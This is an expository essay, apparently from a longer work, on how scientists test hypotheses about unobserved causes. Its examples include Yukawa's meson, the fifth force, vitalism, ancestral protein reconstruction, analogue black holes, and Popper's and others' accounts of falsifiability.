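Without $\lambda^2$, this is the equation for the electric potential, and its steady, symmetrical solution is $1/r$. Yukawa's extra term changes the solution to $e^{-\lambda r}/r$, which gives the force a range of about $1/\lambda$. At five times that distance, the potential is less than one per cent of its value without the extra term.

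The analogy also supplied a particle. In quantum theory the photon accompanies the electromagnetic field, so Yukawa expected his field to have a particle of its own. Brown (1986), in *Hideki Yukawa and the Meson Theory*, notes that he called these particles "heavy quanta" to distinguish them from the quanta of light. Their mass follows from the range. From the binding energy of heavy hydrogen and the scattering of neutrons by protons, Yukawa estimated that $\lambda$ lay between $10^{12}$ and $10^{13}$ per centimetre. He took $5 \times 10^{12}$, which is $5 \times 10^{14}$ per metre and corresponds to a range of $2 \times 10^{-15}$ metres. With $\hbar$ for Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$ and $c$ for the speed of light,

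$$m = \frac{\hbar\lambda}{c} = \frac{1.05\times10^{-34} \times 5\times10^{14}}{3\times10^{8}} \approx 1.8\times10^{-28}\ \text{kg}$$

This is about 200 times the mass of an electron. The estimate was rough, since his range for $\lambda$ gives masses from about 40 to 390 electron masses.

A force with a heavier carrier has a shorter range because quantum theory allows a particle to exist briefly without the energy needed to create it, and the more energy it needs, the less time it can exist. The textbook chapter *The Yukawa Particle and the Heisenberg Uncertainty Principle Revisited* uses this reasoning to reach the same mass. Light takes about $3.3 \times 10^{-24}$ seconds to cross $10^{-15}$ metres, and a particle that exists for that long can have an energy of about 100 million electronvolts, or 200 electron masses.

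Nobody had seen such a particle, and Yukawa admitted that this made the theory look wrong. He suggested why it might have escaped notice. A nucleus can release the particle only if it has at least $mc^2$ of energy to spare, and ordinary nuclear reactions release much less. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, do have enough energy, and he suggested that the new particle might be connected with the showers of particles they produce.

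In 1937 physicists discovered a new particle in cosmic rays, now called the muon, with a mass about 207 times the electron's. It seemed to be the particle Yukawa had postulated to explain the force that binds protons and neutrons. Yukawa's particle had to interact strongly with both, so a nucleus should absorb a slow, negatively charged one almost immediately. But in Rome, Marcello Conversi, Ettore Pancini and Oreste Piccioni stopped negative muons in carbon and found that most lasted long enough to decay, a result they published in 1947. In the same year, as Fermilab recounts, Cecil Powell discovered the pion, which did have the properties Yukawa had predicted.

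The pion's mass is about 273 times the electron's, so the wrong particle had matched Yukawa's figure of 200 more closely than the right one did. His estimate was too rough for a match in mass to identify the particle. The experiment with carbon was a better test because a carrier of the nuclear force would almost certainly have behaved differently in it. Later physicists found that the pion consists of a quark and an antiquark. Yukawa's formula still describes the outer part of the force between protons and neutrons well.

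### The fifth force

By the 1980s physicists recognised four fundamental forces: gravity, electromagnetism and two that act within nuclei. In 1986 Fischbach and his colleagues proposed another. They had reanalysed measurements by the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös, who early in the century had compared how gravity acts on different materials. Newton's theory implies no difference, but Fischbach's group found signs of one. They combined gravity with a term like Yukawa's, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives:

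$$V = -\frac{G m_1 m_2}{r}\left[1 + \alpha e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

$V$ is the potential energy of two masses, $G$ is the gravitational constant, and $\lambda$ is the range, not its inverse as in Yukawa's formula. The reanalysis suggested a strength $\alpha$ of about 0.01 and a range of about 100 metres. The strength was also supposed to depend on what the objects were made of, so that copper and aluminium would attract each other slightly differently from copper and lead.

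Like the nuclear force, this force should have a particle that carries it. Fischbach (2015) writes that it would presumably come from the exchange of an ultra-light particle, of a kind predicted by several theories that unify the known forces. For a range of 100 metres, Yukawa's relation between range and mass gives a particle mass of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ electronvolts, about 260 trillion times less than an electron's. Nobody could hope to detect the particle directly, but they could hope to detect the force. The formula implies a change of about 0.7 per cent in the attraction between two bodies 100 metres apart and only about 0.0005 per cent at one kilometre. Astronomers would not have noticed the force in the orbits of planets, so the long success of Newton's theory did not rule it out.

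Some independent evidence came from Australian mine shafts, where geophysicists had been measuring gravity since 1981. They found hints of a repulsive force about one per cent as strong as gravity, with a range of a few hundred metres. Physics Today reported in October 1986 that the uncertainty was almost half as large as the effect. Cliffs and hillsides allowed another test, because a large mass of rock on one side should push or pull different materials unequally if the force existed. In 1987 Peter Thieberger floated a hollow copper sphere in a tank of water near the edge of a cliff in New Jersey and saw it drift slowly away from the cliff, which was consistent with the hypothesis. A group at the University of Washington hung beryllium and copper weights from a sensitive balance beside a hill and saw no effect.

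Physics Today's *From Mine Shafts to Cliffs* (1988) described the force's existence as an open question. After many more experiments, physicists agreed that the force did not exist, and later searches have not changed that conclusion. The proposal was wrong, but it was precise enough for people to find this out within a few years. The experiments excluded certain combinations of strength and range, including the one Fischbach's group had proposed.

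The experiments could not exclude every new force of this kind, because one that was weak enough or short-ranged enough would go undetected in all of them. But a null result can still be useful long after the original question is settled. For example, *Constraining hidden photons* uses the 1936 measurement on concentric shells to exclude some combinations of mass and strength for a hypothetical relative of the photon that nobody was considering at the time.

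### Vital force

In the 1780s the German naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach proposed a *formative drive* to explain how embryos take shape and how a freshwater polyp regrows severed parts. He compared this drive to gravity, which was also a name for an unknown cause with constant, observable effects. He was addressing a real problem, because mechanics could explain how a clock runs but not how an animal replaces a lost part.

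Some proponents of vitalism, the view that living things depend on a special force or principle, made claims that chemists refuted, though many people remember the doctrine as empty. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius thought that elements followed different laws in living bodies, so that chemists could take organic compounds apart but could not build them from their elements. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, without using an animal's kidneys. A vitalist could reply that Wöhler's starting material came from animal remains, which might still contain some vital influence. Hermann Kolbe ruled out this reply in 1845 by making acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, in a series of steps starting from carbon and sulphur.

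Other versions failed in a similar way. If a vital force added energy of its own, animals would give off more heat than their food could account for. Max Rubner kept dogs in a heat-measuring chamber and reported in 1894 that the heat they gave off matched the amount expected from their food to within about one per cent. Louis Pasteur held that only living yeast could ferment sugar into alcohol. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from ground yeast fermented sugar without any living cells. Pasteur's claim was a good hypothesis because an experiment like Buchner's could test it.

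Hans Driesch had perhaps the best evidence for vitalism. In 1891 he separated the two cells of a newly divided sea-urchin egg, and each grew into a small but complete larva. He reasoned that no machine can be cut in half and leave two whole machines, which was a fair objection to the mechanical theories of his day. He later attributed the result to *entelechy*, a non-material principle guiding an organism towards its complete form. But when biologists separated the first two cells of a comb jelly, each grew into a half-larva with four rows of swimming plates instead of eight. Driesch had no rule for when entelechy would restore the whole animal, so it was compatible with both results. His experiment therefore refuted a simple mechanical account of development but did not test entelechy.

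The French playwright Molière mocked explanations of this kind in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). A candidate for a medical degree explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep, and the examiners applaud. The answer has a little content, since it places the cause in the opium rather than in the patient's expectations, but it can't be used to predict how much opium a person needs or which other substances would work. In the early nineteenth century Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine, the ingredient in opium that causes sleep, and doctors could then weigh out a dose of it.

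### Newton's missing cause

Blumenbach was right that Newton had not explained gravity. In the 1713 edition of his *Principia*, Newton wrote that he could not find the cause of gravity's properties from the phenomena and that he would "feign no hypotheses". Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz complained that a pull across space with nothing to transmit it was an occult quality, much like a dormitive virtue. In *A Treatise on Electricity*, an eighteenth-century critic predicted that people who thought for themselves would soon be equally ashamed of both.

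Newton's law of gravity could be tested even though no one knew what caused gravity. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so an inverse-square law implies that the apple's acceleration is $60^2$, or 3,600, times the moon's. An apple accelerates at 9.8 metres per second per second, and dividing by 3,600 gives 0.0027. Astronomers can also calculate the moon's acceleration without assuming the law, using the size of its orbit and the length of the month, and they get the same figure. An inverse-cube law would have given a figure 60 times smaller. Vitalists had no comparable calculation for the formative drive.

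A missing mechanism can still become a problem later. Falconer points out that Priestley's law, like Newton's, described the force without explaining how it acted, and that this was enough while charges stayed at rest. By the mid-nineteenth century, physicists also needed to account for moving charges. Maxwell did so with a field theory and Wilhelm Weber with a force that depended on velocity. Both kept the inverse-square law for charges at rest.

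Blumenbach borrowed from Newton only the practice of leaving a cause unexplained. Priestley borrowed a mathematical form, which gave Cavendish an exponent to measure, and Yukawa and Fischbach borrowed forms that required a range and a strength. Having such quantities to measure mattered much more than overall resemblance. Electricity repels as well as attracts, and the nuclear force hardly acts outside the nucleus, so neither is much like the force it was modeled on. The proposed fifth force resembled its model, gravity, far more closely, but it did not exist.

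## Inferring what cannot be observed, from ancestral genes to black holes

Cavendish could test Priestley's conjecture because he could electrify a metal sphere and examine what was inside it. A biologist who wants to know how a protein worked 450 million years ago has no sample, since genes do not survive in fossils for nearly that long. A physicist who wants to know whether black holes give off radiation has no black hole to experiment on. Both have to infer the answer from a system they can study, and the inference can be no stronger than the connection between that system and the one they are asking about.

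### Reconstructing a lost protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a gene determines their order. Offspring inherit copies of the gene with occasional errors. In 1963 Linus Pauling and Emile Zuckerkandl, who had been comparing the blood protein haemoglobin in different animals, argued in *Chemical Paleogenetics* that related proteins in living species retain enough of the ancestral order for scientists to infer it. They predicted that chemists would one day make extinct proteins and study them. Steven Benner's group was among the first to do so, in 1990, with a digestive enzyme from an extinct relative of cattle.

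The method, *ancestral sequence reconstruction*, begins with related sequences from living species. The first search in *Ancestral Protein Reconstruction Uncovers a Thermotolerant Rieske Oxygenase* returned about 38,000 of them, and the researchers eventually worked with 1,271 representatives. Four short ones are enough to show the steps. Each letter stands for an amino acid:

| Species | Sequence | After alignment |
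|---|---|---|
| W | KLDGS | K L D G S |
| X | KLDGS | K L D G S |
| Y | KLES | K L E – S |
| Z | KVEGS | K V E G S |

The first step is *alignment*, lining up the amino acids that descend from the same ancestral amino acid. Y's sequence is one letter short, probably because one of its ancestors lost an amino acid, and a gap in the fourth position lines its S up with the others.

The second step is to infer the family tree. W and X have a D at a site where Y and Z have an E, so the simplest tree pairs W with X and Y with Z. Real programs compare many trees using every site, and use sequences from more distant relatives to place the root.

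The third step is to choose a *substitution model*, which gives the probability that one amino acid replaces another along a branch of the tree. Biologists estimate these probabilities from large collections of known proteins. In this example, each site has only two possible amino acids, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a switch along each of the tree's six branches.

The model then gives a probability for each possible ancestor. At the second site, W, X and Y have L and Z has V. If the common ancestor of all four had L, the probability of this pattern is

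$$(0.9 \times 0.81 + 0.1 \times 0.01) \times 0.09 \approx 0.066$$

The bracket covers W and X. Either their own ancestor kept the L and both of them kept it too (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or it switched to V and both switched back. The factor 0.09 covers Y and Z. These two differ, so exactly one of them must have switched, whatever their own ancestor had. If the common ancestor of all four had V instead, the probability is

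$$(0.1 \times 0.81 + 0.9 \times 0.01) \times 0.09 \approx 0.008$$

L is therefore about eight times as likely as V, so its probability is 0.89 if nothing else favours either. At the first and last sites, where all four species agree, the shared residue has a probability above 0.98. At the third site, D and E are equally likely. Biologists often treat gaps separately by looking for the fewest gains and losses, as in *Vanillyl alcohol oxidase from Diplodia corticola*, and here a single loss in Y explains the gap. The ancestor was probably KLDGS or KLEGS.

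Finally, researchers translate the inferred protein back into a gene, synthesise the DNA and insert it into living cells, which make the protein. *Resurrection and characterization of ancestral xylose transporters* describes these steps for proteins that carry sugar into yeast cells.

The result is rarely an exact copy of the ancestor. If a protein has 200 amino acids, each with an independent 0.98 probability of being correct, the chance that all are correct is below 2 per cent. Researchers therefore check whether the doubtful sites matter. *Favorable epistasis in ancestral diterpene synthases promoted convergent evolution* describes alternative versions of its proteins, some made with the second-best amino acids at doubtful sites and others based on a different tree. If all the versions work the same way, the conclusion about function does not depend on which of them is right.

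The argument relies on descent rather than on counting similarities. If a biologist adds twenty close relatives of Z, all with V at the second site, then 21 of the 24 sequences have V, and a simple count would assign V to the ancestor. The calculation still gives L a probability of about 0.89, because Z and its relatives inherited their V from one recent ancestor and together provide little more evidence than Z alone. Biologists use similarities to build the tree, but the tree then determines how much weight each similarity deserves.

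### A receptor older than its hormone

Joseph Thornton's group applied the method to receptors, the proteins that let cells respond to hormones. Humans have one receptor that responds to aldosterone, which regulates salt, and a similar one that responds to the stress hormone cortisol but not to aldosterone. Both descend from a single gene that existed more than 450 million years ago, long before any animal made aldosterone. It is hard to see how natural selection could have favoured the receptor before the hormone existed, or the hormone before a receptor could detect it.

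In 2006 Jamie Bridgham, Sean Carroll and Thornton reported that the resurrected ancestor of the two receptors already responded to aldosterone. It had evolved to work with older hormones of similar shape, and aldosterone happened to fit as well. They then introduced two amino acid changes from the cortisol receptor's lineage. Like the modern cortisol receptor, the altered ancestor responded to cortisol but hardly at all to aldosterone. One of the changes almost disabled the receptor on its own, so the other probably came first.

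Lampreys and hagfish provide some support that does not rely on the reconstruction. Their ancestors branched off before the two receptors separated, so they have only one receptor of this kind. They make no aldosterone, but their receptor responds to it.

### Checking against known ancestors

Researchers can check whether an inferred ancestral sequence is correct only in a family whose ancestors they have kept, so living fish are not enough. In 1992 David Hillis and colleagues created such a family by growing a bacteria-infecting virus with a chemical that causes mutations. They split the population at chosen points and kept a record of each ancestor, then tried to work out the history from the final viruses alone. All five methods they used found the correct branching order. One also inferred where certain enzymes cut the ancestors' DNA, with more than 98 per cent accuracy.

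In *An experimental phylogeny to benchmark ancestral sequence reconstruction* (2016), Randall, Radford and colleagues used a single gene and also examined how the proteins worked. They put the gene for a red fluorescent protein through repeated rounds of random mutation, sometimes keeping two variants so that the tree would branch. The finished tree had 17 known ancestors and 19 final proteins, whose colours ranged from red to blue. Five reconstruction procedures, given only the final sequences and the correct tree, identified 97.88 to 98.17 per cent of the ancestral amino acids, though all five were less accurate towards the root.

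The group then made all 34 incorrect proteins and compared them with the true ancestors. Only one had a clearly different colour. In that lineage, a mutation had turned the protein from red to green, and another soon reversed it. All five procedures missed both changes and inferred a red ancestor where the real one was green.

Brightness was much harder to recover. Allowing some sites to change faster than others reduced the number of sequence errors only from 72 to 71, but the errors fell at different sites, and the average error in brightness dropped from 51 to 42 per cent. Sequence accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular property is right. The simplest method, which looks for the fewest changes, gave the least accurate brightness.

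These tests were also easier than most real cases. Randall and colleagues gave the programs the correct tree, and no protein in it had gained or lost an amino acid. Someone studying a protein from 450 million years ago has to infer the tree too.

A further bias affects the argument that early life lived in hot water, which biologists have based on heat-resistant reconstructions. In 2006 Williams and colleagues simulated evolving proteins and found that reconstructions that use the most probable amino acid at every site tend to be more stable than the true ancestors. Natural proteins contain some rare amino acids that make them slightly less stable, and always choosing the most probable one removes these. Drawing each amino acid at random according to its probability avoided the bias in the simulations.

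### Saussure's missing sounds

Linguists reconstruct lost languages in much the same way. Most languages of Europe, Iran and northern India descend from one unwritten language, Proto-Indo-European. In 1879 Ferdinand de Saussure argued that it had contained sounds that no known descendant preserved.

Saussure's evidence was a pattern in Greek roots. The root for "leave" appears as *leip-* and, in a reduced form without the *e*, as *lip-*. The root for "stand" appears in some dialects as *stā-*, with a long vowel, and in reduced form as *sta-*. He proposed that the long vowel had once been an *e* followed by a lost sound, which he wrote as *A*. The full root was then *steA-*, and both roots followed the same rule: dropping the *e* reduced *steA-* to *stA-* and *leip-* to *lip-*.

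Many linguists regarded the lost sounds in Saussure's theory as algebraic symbols rather than real sounds. In 1915 Bedřich Hrozný deciphered Hittite, a language on clay tablets dug up in Turkey, and showed that it was Indo-European. In 1927 Jerzy Kuryłowicz pointed out that Hittite had a consonant, *ḫ*, in places where the theory required a lost sound. For example, the root meaning "protect" has a long vowel in Latin *pāstor*, "shepherd", and *ḫ* in the Hittite verb *paḫs-*. The match is incomplete, because linguists now postulate three such sounds and Hittite shows no clear trace of one of them. But Saussure died in 1913, before anyone could read the tablets, so he could not have fitted his theory to them.

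Resemblance alone would have been a poor guide here too. Latin *deus* and Greek *theos* look alike and both mean "god", but they come from different roots. The same word for "two" gave rise to both Latin *duo* and Armenian *erku*, which look nothing alike. Linguists can tell because a change in pronunciation usually affects every word with that sound in the same position, so they can check a proposed ancestor against hundreds of other words.

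Archaeologists sometimes have a looser version of this connection. Moche potters in ancient Peru put odd marks on the necks of their pots. Potters in the same region today use similar marks to tell their work apart when they share a kiln, and in 1971 Christopher Donnan suggested that the Moche had done the same. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* notes that the present population is continuous with the Moche and that pottery techniques can last for a very long time. But nobody knows the rules by which such customs change, and Donnan offered his suggestion only as an interesting hypothesis for others to test.

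### A black hole made of sound

Black holes share no common ancestor with anything in a laboratory, so physicists need another kind of connection between the two. A black hole's gravity is so strong that light cannot escape from within a boundary called the *horizon*. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that quantum effects at the horizon should produce pairs of particles, with one escaping and the other falling in. To a distant observer, the escaping particles would look like the faint glow of a warm object.

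Nobody has observed this *Hawking radiation*. For a black hole as massive as the sun, it would be roughly a hundred million times colder than the microwave background that fills space, according to *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (Thébault, 2016). Thébault compares detecting it to looking for the heat of an ice cube in front of a nuclear explosion.

William Unruh suggested a substitute. In 1972, as *Hawking for everyone* (2024) recounts, he imagined a fish screaming as it goes over a waterfall. Below a certain point the water falls faster than sound travels through it, so no scream from there can reach the top. Nearly ten years later he showed that the equations for sound in such a flow have the same form as those for a field near a black hole. Hawking's calculation should therefore apply to sound as well, with a temperature given by

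$$k_B T = \frac{\hbar}{2\pi}\,\frac{d(v-c)}{dx}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the flow, $c$ is the speed of sound in it and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The slope, measured at the point where $v$ equals $c$, expresses how abruptly the flow overtakes the sound.

Jeff Steinhauer's group at the Technion in Israel built such a flow from a *Bose-Einstein condensate*, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum fluid. *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature* (Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) describes a version with 8,000 rubidium atoms. The atoms poured over a step created by a laser, like water over a fall. Outside the horizon, the gas moved at 0.23 millimetres per second and sound at 0.52. Inside, the gas moved at 0.90 and sound at 0.31, so sound could not get back out. The flow gained about 0.29 millimetres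 per second on the sound for every thousandth of a millimetre, for which the formula predicted a temperature of 0.35 billionths of a degree above absolute zero.

Researchers can observe both sides of this horizon, which would be impossible with a black hole. If the horizon emits sound in pairs, the gas density at points outside should correlate with the density at matching points inside. The group found this correlation over 7,400 runs. Its strength at different wavelengths agreed well with a thermal spectrum at the predicted temperature, and the comparison had no free parameters.

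Kolobov, Golubkov and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous Hawking radiation and beyond*, then followed the radiation over time, repeating the experiment 97,000 times in 124 days of continuous measurement. The radiation was almost absent just after the horizon formed, then rose to the predicted level and stayed there at six successive measurements. A second horizon later formed inside the first, and waves from it made the outer horizon emit far more radiation.

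Some physicists have doubts about these results. Steinhauer first reported such correlations in *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement* (2015). Ulf Leonhardt disputed that claim in *Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation* (2016), and Steinhauer replied. *Spontaneous Hawking Radiation from Dynamical Black-Hole Formation in Quantum Spin Systems* (2026) describes the interpretation of the condensate experiments as still under discussion.

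Most experiments in other materials have been weaker tests because researchers stimulated the emission by sending in waves, whereas a black hole should radiate spontaneously, with nothing coming in. In *Measurement of stimulated Hawking emission in an analogue system*, Weinfurtner, Tedford and colleagues (2010) sent long waves up a channel towards an obstacle, where the fast current blocked them and converted them into short ones. The heights of the converted waves fitted the thermal pattern. *Analogue Hawking radiation in nonlinear quantum optics* (2026) reports that nearly all the optical experiments it reviews also used stimulated emission. Other researchers have built an analogue from ten superconducting quantum circuits, according to *Dissipative Effects in Transmission Line Analogues of Hawking Radiation* (2026).

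### Can a fluid confirm anything about a black hole?

Even if the condensate emits exactly what the formula predicts, applying the result to black holes requires a further argument. Shared equations are not enough, because physicists are unsure whether the equations hold for black holes. Hawking combined quantum theory with a smooth, classical spacetime. But radiation loses energy as it climbs away from the horizon, so the radiation a distant observer receives must have started with extremely short wavelengths. Some were shorter than the Planck length, about $10^{-35}$ metres, at which physicists expect smooth spacetime to break down. The sound calculation has a similar flaw because it relies on wavelengths so short that the gas no longer behaves as a smooth fluid.

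In 2005 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed that, under certain conditions, the physics of very short wavelengths makes almost no difference to the radiation in either system. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, base their argument for confirmation on this result. They consider four statements:

- $X$: very short-wavelength physics does not significantly affect Hawking radiation.
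- $M$: Hawking's model describes black holes adequately.
- $A$: the corresponding model describes the laboratory system adequately.
- $E$: the experiment detects the predicted effect.

If $X$ is true, both $M$ and $A$ are more probable, and $A$ makes $E$ more probable. Without $X$, nothing connects the experiment to black holes, and $E$ leaves the probability of $M$ unchanged. With it, $E$ raises the probability of $A$, which raises that of $X$ and therefore that of $M$. The increase is

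$$P(M \mid E) - P(M) = \frac{x(1-x)}{P(E)}\,(m_1-m_0)(a_1-a_0)(e_1-e_0)$$

Here $x$ is the initial probability of $X$. The probability of $M$ is $m_1$ if $X$ is true and $m_0$ if it is false, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the corresponding probabilities for $A$. The probability of $E$ is $e_1$ if $A$ is true and $e_0$ if it is false. The increase is positive whenever each bracket is positive and $x$ is neither 0 nor 1.

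For example, suppose that $X$ has a probability of 0.6, that $M$ has a probability of 0.9 with $X$ and 0.2 without it, that $A$ has 0.9 with $X$ and 0.4 without it, and that $E$ has 0.9 with $A$ and 0.1 without it. The initial probability of $M$ is 0.62. One successful experiment raises it to 0.72, and four successes in four different materials raise it to 0.87. No number of experiments can raise it above 0.9, because that is its value when $X$ is certain. Dardashti and colleagues prove that there is always such a limit, and they conclude that even a very wide range of analogues would not provide conclusive support. Thébault, one of the four, had earlier written alone that the support might become conclusive.

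Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object that this reasoning assumes what is in doubt. In their view, an experiment on a fluid can support the claim that anything accurately described by Hawking's theory will radiate, but not the claim that real black holes radiate, because that depends on whether the theory describes them. They regard the Bayesian version as a milder case of the same mistake, because linking $X$ to $M$ already assumes that black holes probably belong with the laboratory systems, and physicists could then grow more confident "without ever looking at a black hole". They also point out that Unruh and Schützhold's argument requires a violation of relativity at very short distances, which other experiments make unlikely.

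They illustrate the objection with consciousness. Suppose one philosopher gives a probability of 0.75 to the thesis that anything organised like a human mind is conscious, even the whole population of China if its members exchanged signals in the right way, and another gives it 0.01. It would be absurd if observing thousands of conscious humans gradually persuaded the second philosopher about China, but the theorem does not imply this. Both philosophers already expect humans to be conscious, so these observations do not favour the thesis over its denial, and the increase in its probability is zero.

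The example does reveal a problem for the condensate experiments, because physicists expected those results too. Muñoz de Nova and colleagues cite calculations, based on the known physics of condensates, that predict the temperature should agree with the formula to within 10 per cent. If that physics already implies the result, whatever happens to spacetime at the Planck length, then $a_1$ and $a_0$ are nearly equal and the experiment provides almost no support for $M$. In a related theorem, Dardashti and colleagues prove that experiments on less well understood materials, such as superfluid helium-3, provide more support than experiments on condensates.

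With the numbers above, failing to detect the effect would lower the probability of $M$ from 0.62 to 0.42, but few physicists would react like that. *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity* (2025) concludes that if a fluid experiment disagreed with theory, physicists should reject the analogy, since they understand ordinary fluids much better than black holes. By the rules of probability, a success can raise the probability of $M$ only if a failure would lower it, so someone who would have dismissed a failure as a fact about fluids cannot count a success as evidence about black holes.

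Bartha takes a middle position in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*. He accepts the theorem but uses a thought experiment to show what it depends on. Someone tosses a coin out of sight. If it lands heads, an assistant puts a coin biased towards heads in each of two boxes, and if it lands tails, a coin biased towards tails in each. Someone then takes one box out of the room. Tossing the coin from the other box provides evidence about the missing coin. If the biased coins land on their favoured side 80 per cent of the time, a single head raises the probability that the missing coin favours heads from 0.5 to 0.8.

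Now suppose the assistant tosses separately for each box. The same head from the same box then provides no evidence about the missing coin. Bartha concludes that the inference depends on assuming a set-up that guarantees the two coins match, and that giving $X$ only a modest probability does not weaken this assumption. For black holes, the corresponding assumption is that a single fact about short wavelengths holds for both gas and spacetime. If there are two separate facts, one about atoms and one about quantum gravity, the experiment reveals only the first.

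Crowther and colleagues are therefore right that the laboratory results cannot establish the connection on which the inference depends, but they go too far if they mean that nothing else could. Bartha suggests that general theory, or observable facts about black holes, might still justify the connection. Reconstructions of ancient proteins rely on a similar assumption, that genes changed in the distant past much as they do now, but biologists can watch genes being copied and can breed families of viruses to check the method. By contrast, nobody has been able to check a prediction from a fluid experiment against a black hole.

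Crowther and colleagues and *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) both argue that analogue experiments can be useful without confirming anything about black holes. The experiments show that the effect can occur in a real material, and they help theorists understand their equations. A direct test would require a much smaller black hole than any astronomers have found, because the predicted temperature rises as the mass falls. Kolobov and colleagues mention two possible sources of microscopic black holes, particle accelerators and the early universe.

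## How to tell a testable mechanism from a plausible story

Nobody has measured the radiation of a black hole, but Hawking's formula gives it a definite temperature, so a measurement could show that he was wrong. Driesch's entelechy was compatible with whatever an embryo did, so no observation of an embryo could have counted against it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this difference central to his account of science.

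### What a hypothesis forbids

Popper (1963), in *Science as Falsification*, traces the idea of falsifiability to Vienna in 1919, where he worked for a time with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper once described to him a child whose case did not seem to fit this theory, and Adler easily used the theory to explain it without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience too.

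To illustrate the problem with Adler's theory, Popper described two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dies trying to save a child. According to the theory, both men felt inferior. The first needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. No behaviour could have counted against the theory. Popper came to see this as a weakness, although Adler's admirers thought it a strength that the theory covered every case.

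In the same year, British astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse. Einstein's theory implied that a star at the sun's edge would appear 1.75 arcseconds out of place (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A calculation from Newton's theory gave half as much, and someone who thought gravity does not affect light would have expected no shift. Einstein's prediction could easily have been wrong, and the photographs could have shown the error.

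Popper concluded that every good scientific theory "is a prohibition", and that the more a theory forbids, the better it is. He also wanted scientists to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. He thought untestable ideas could still have value. He thought Adler might well be right about many things, and that nearly all scientific theories began as myths that people later made testable.

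### Assumptions that share the blame

A hypothesis rarely forbids anything by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment always tests a hypothesis $H$ together with auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$, such as the assumption that the instruments work. If all of them together imply an observation and it fails to appear, then

$$\text{not}\,(H \text{ and } A_1 \text{ and} \dots \text{and } A_n)$$

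At least one of the statements is false, but logic does not settle which.

The eclipse expedition ran into this problem. A telescope in Brazil gave a shift of 1.98 arcseconds and one on the island of Príncipe gave 1.61, but a second telescope in Brazil gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure. The astronomers gave that result little weight because they thought the sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror. They were probably right, since a 1979 remeasurement of the same photographs gave about 1.55, but a determined Newtonian could have blamed the other two telescopes instead.

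*A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method* concludes that rejecting a theory is always a conjecture, so Popper's rules may lead scientists to discard a true theory. Popper accepted much of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a single genuine counter-instance logically refutes a universal law, but that one is never enough in practice. He compared the decision to accept an observation to a jury's verdict, which follows rules and which a later court can overturn.

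He objected to changes that scientists make only to save a theory. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both proposals were legitimate because astronomers could look for the planets.

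### Testing against a rival

Popper's rule is awkward for hypotheses about probabilities. "This coin is fair" forbids no sequence of tosses, not even a hundred heads in a row. The philosopher Elliott Sober avoids the problem by treating every test as a comparison. On his view, $H_1$ is testable against $H_2$ if there is a possible observation $O$ for which

$$\Pr(O \mid H_1 \cdot A) \neq \Pr(O \mid H_2 \cdot A)$$

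A hundred heads do not contradict the claim that the coin is fair, but they are enormously more probable if it has two heads.

Sober also requires that people have reasons for the assumptions $A$ that do not depend on $H_1$ or $H_2$. Someone who attributes noises in the attic to gremlins can always add the assumption that gremlins like to make exactly those noises. The noises are then certain if the gremlin hypothesis is true, but nobody has a reason to believe the added assumption that does not depend on that hypothesis.

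Whether an experiment tests a theory depends on the rival theory. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same fall for an apple, so dropping apples cannot distinguish between them, although it can test either against the view that apples float.

According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a hypothesis passes a *severe test* if the result agrees with it and would probably have agreed less well had the hypothesis been false. In her example, a traveller weighs herself on several scales before and after a holiday, and none of them shows a gain. The same scales do register the difference when she picks up a book of known weight. If she had gained two kilograms, at least one scale would almost certainly have shown it, so the claim that she did not has passed a severe test. A broken scale that always shows 60 kilograms would not test the claim severely, because it would show no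 gain even if she had gained weight.

The two accounts can lead to different conclusions. Evidence may strongly favour one hypothesis over another when both are false, and Sober's comparison does not show that they are false unless someone thinks of a third hypothesis. Mayo's standard is more demanding, because a researcher has to work out how the conclusion could be wrong and whether the test would have detected that error.

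### What one observation is worth

A small calculation shows why forbidding outcomes matters. Suppose that an experiment has ten possible outcomes. A vague hypothesis $V$ gives each of them a probability of 0.1. A precise hypothesis $P$ gives outcome 7 a probability of 0.8 and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among the other nine, which makes about 0.022 each. By the rules of probability,

$$\frac{\Pr(P \mid O)}{\Pr(V \mid O)} = \frac{\Pr(P)}{\Pr(V)} \times \frac{\Pr(O \mid P)}{\Pr(O \mid V)}$$

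The odds after the observation are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave it.

| Observation | Probability on $P$ | Probability on $V$ | Odds of $P$ against $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| outcome 7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | multiply by 8 |
| outcome 3, or any other single one | 0.022 | 0.1 | divide by 4.5 |

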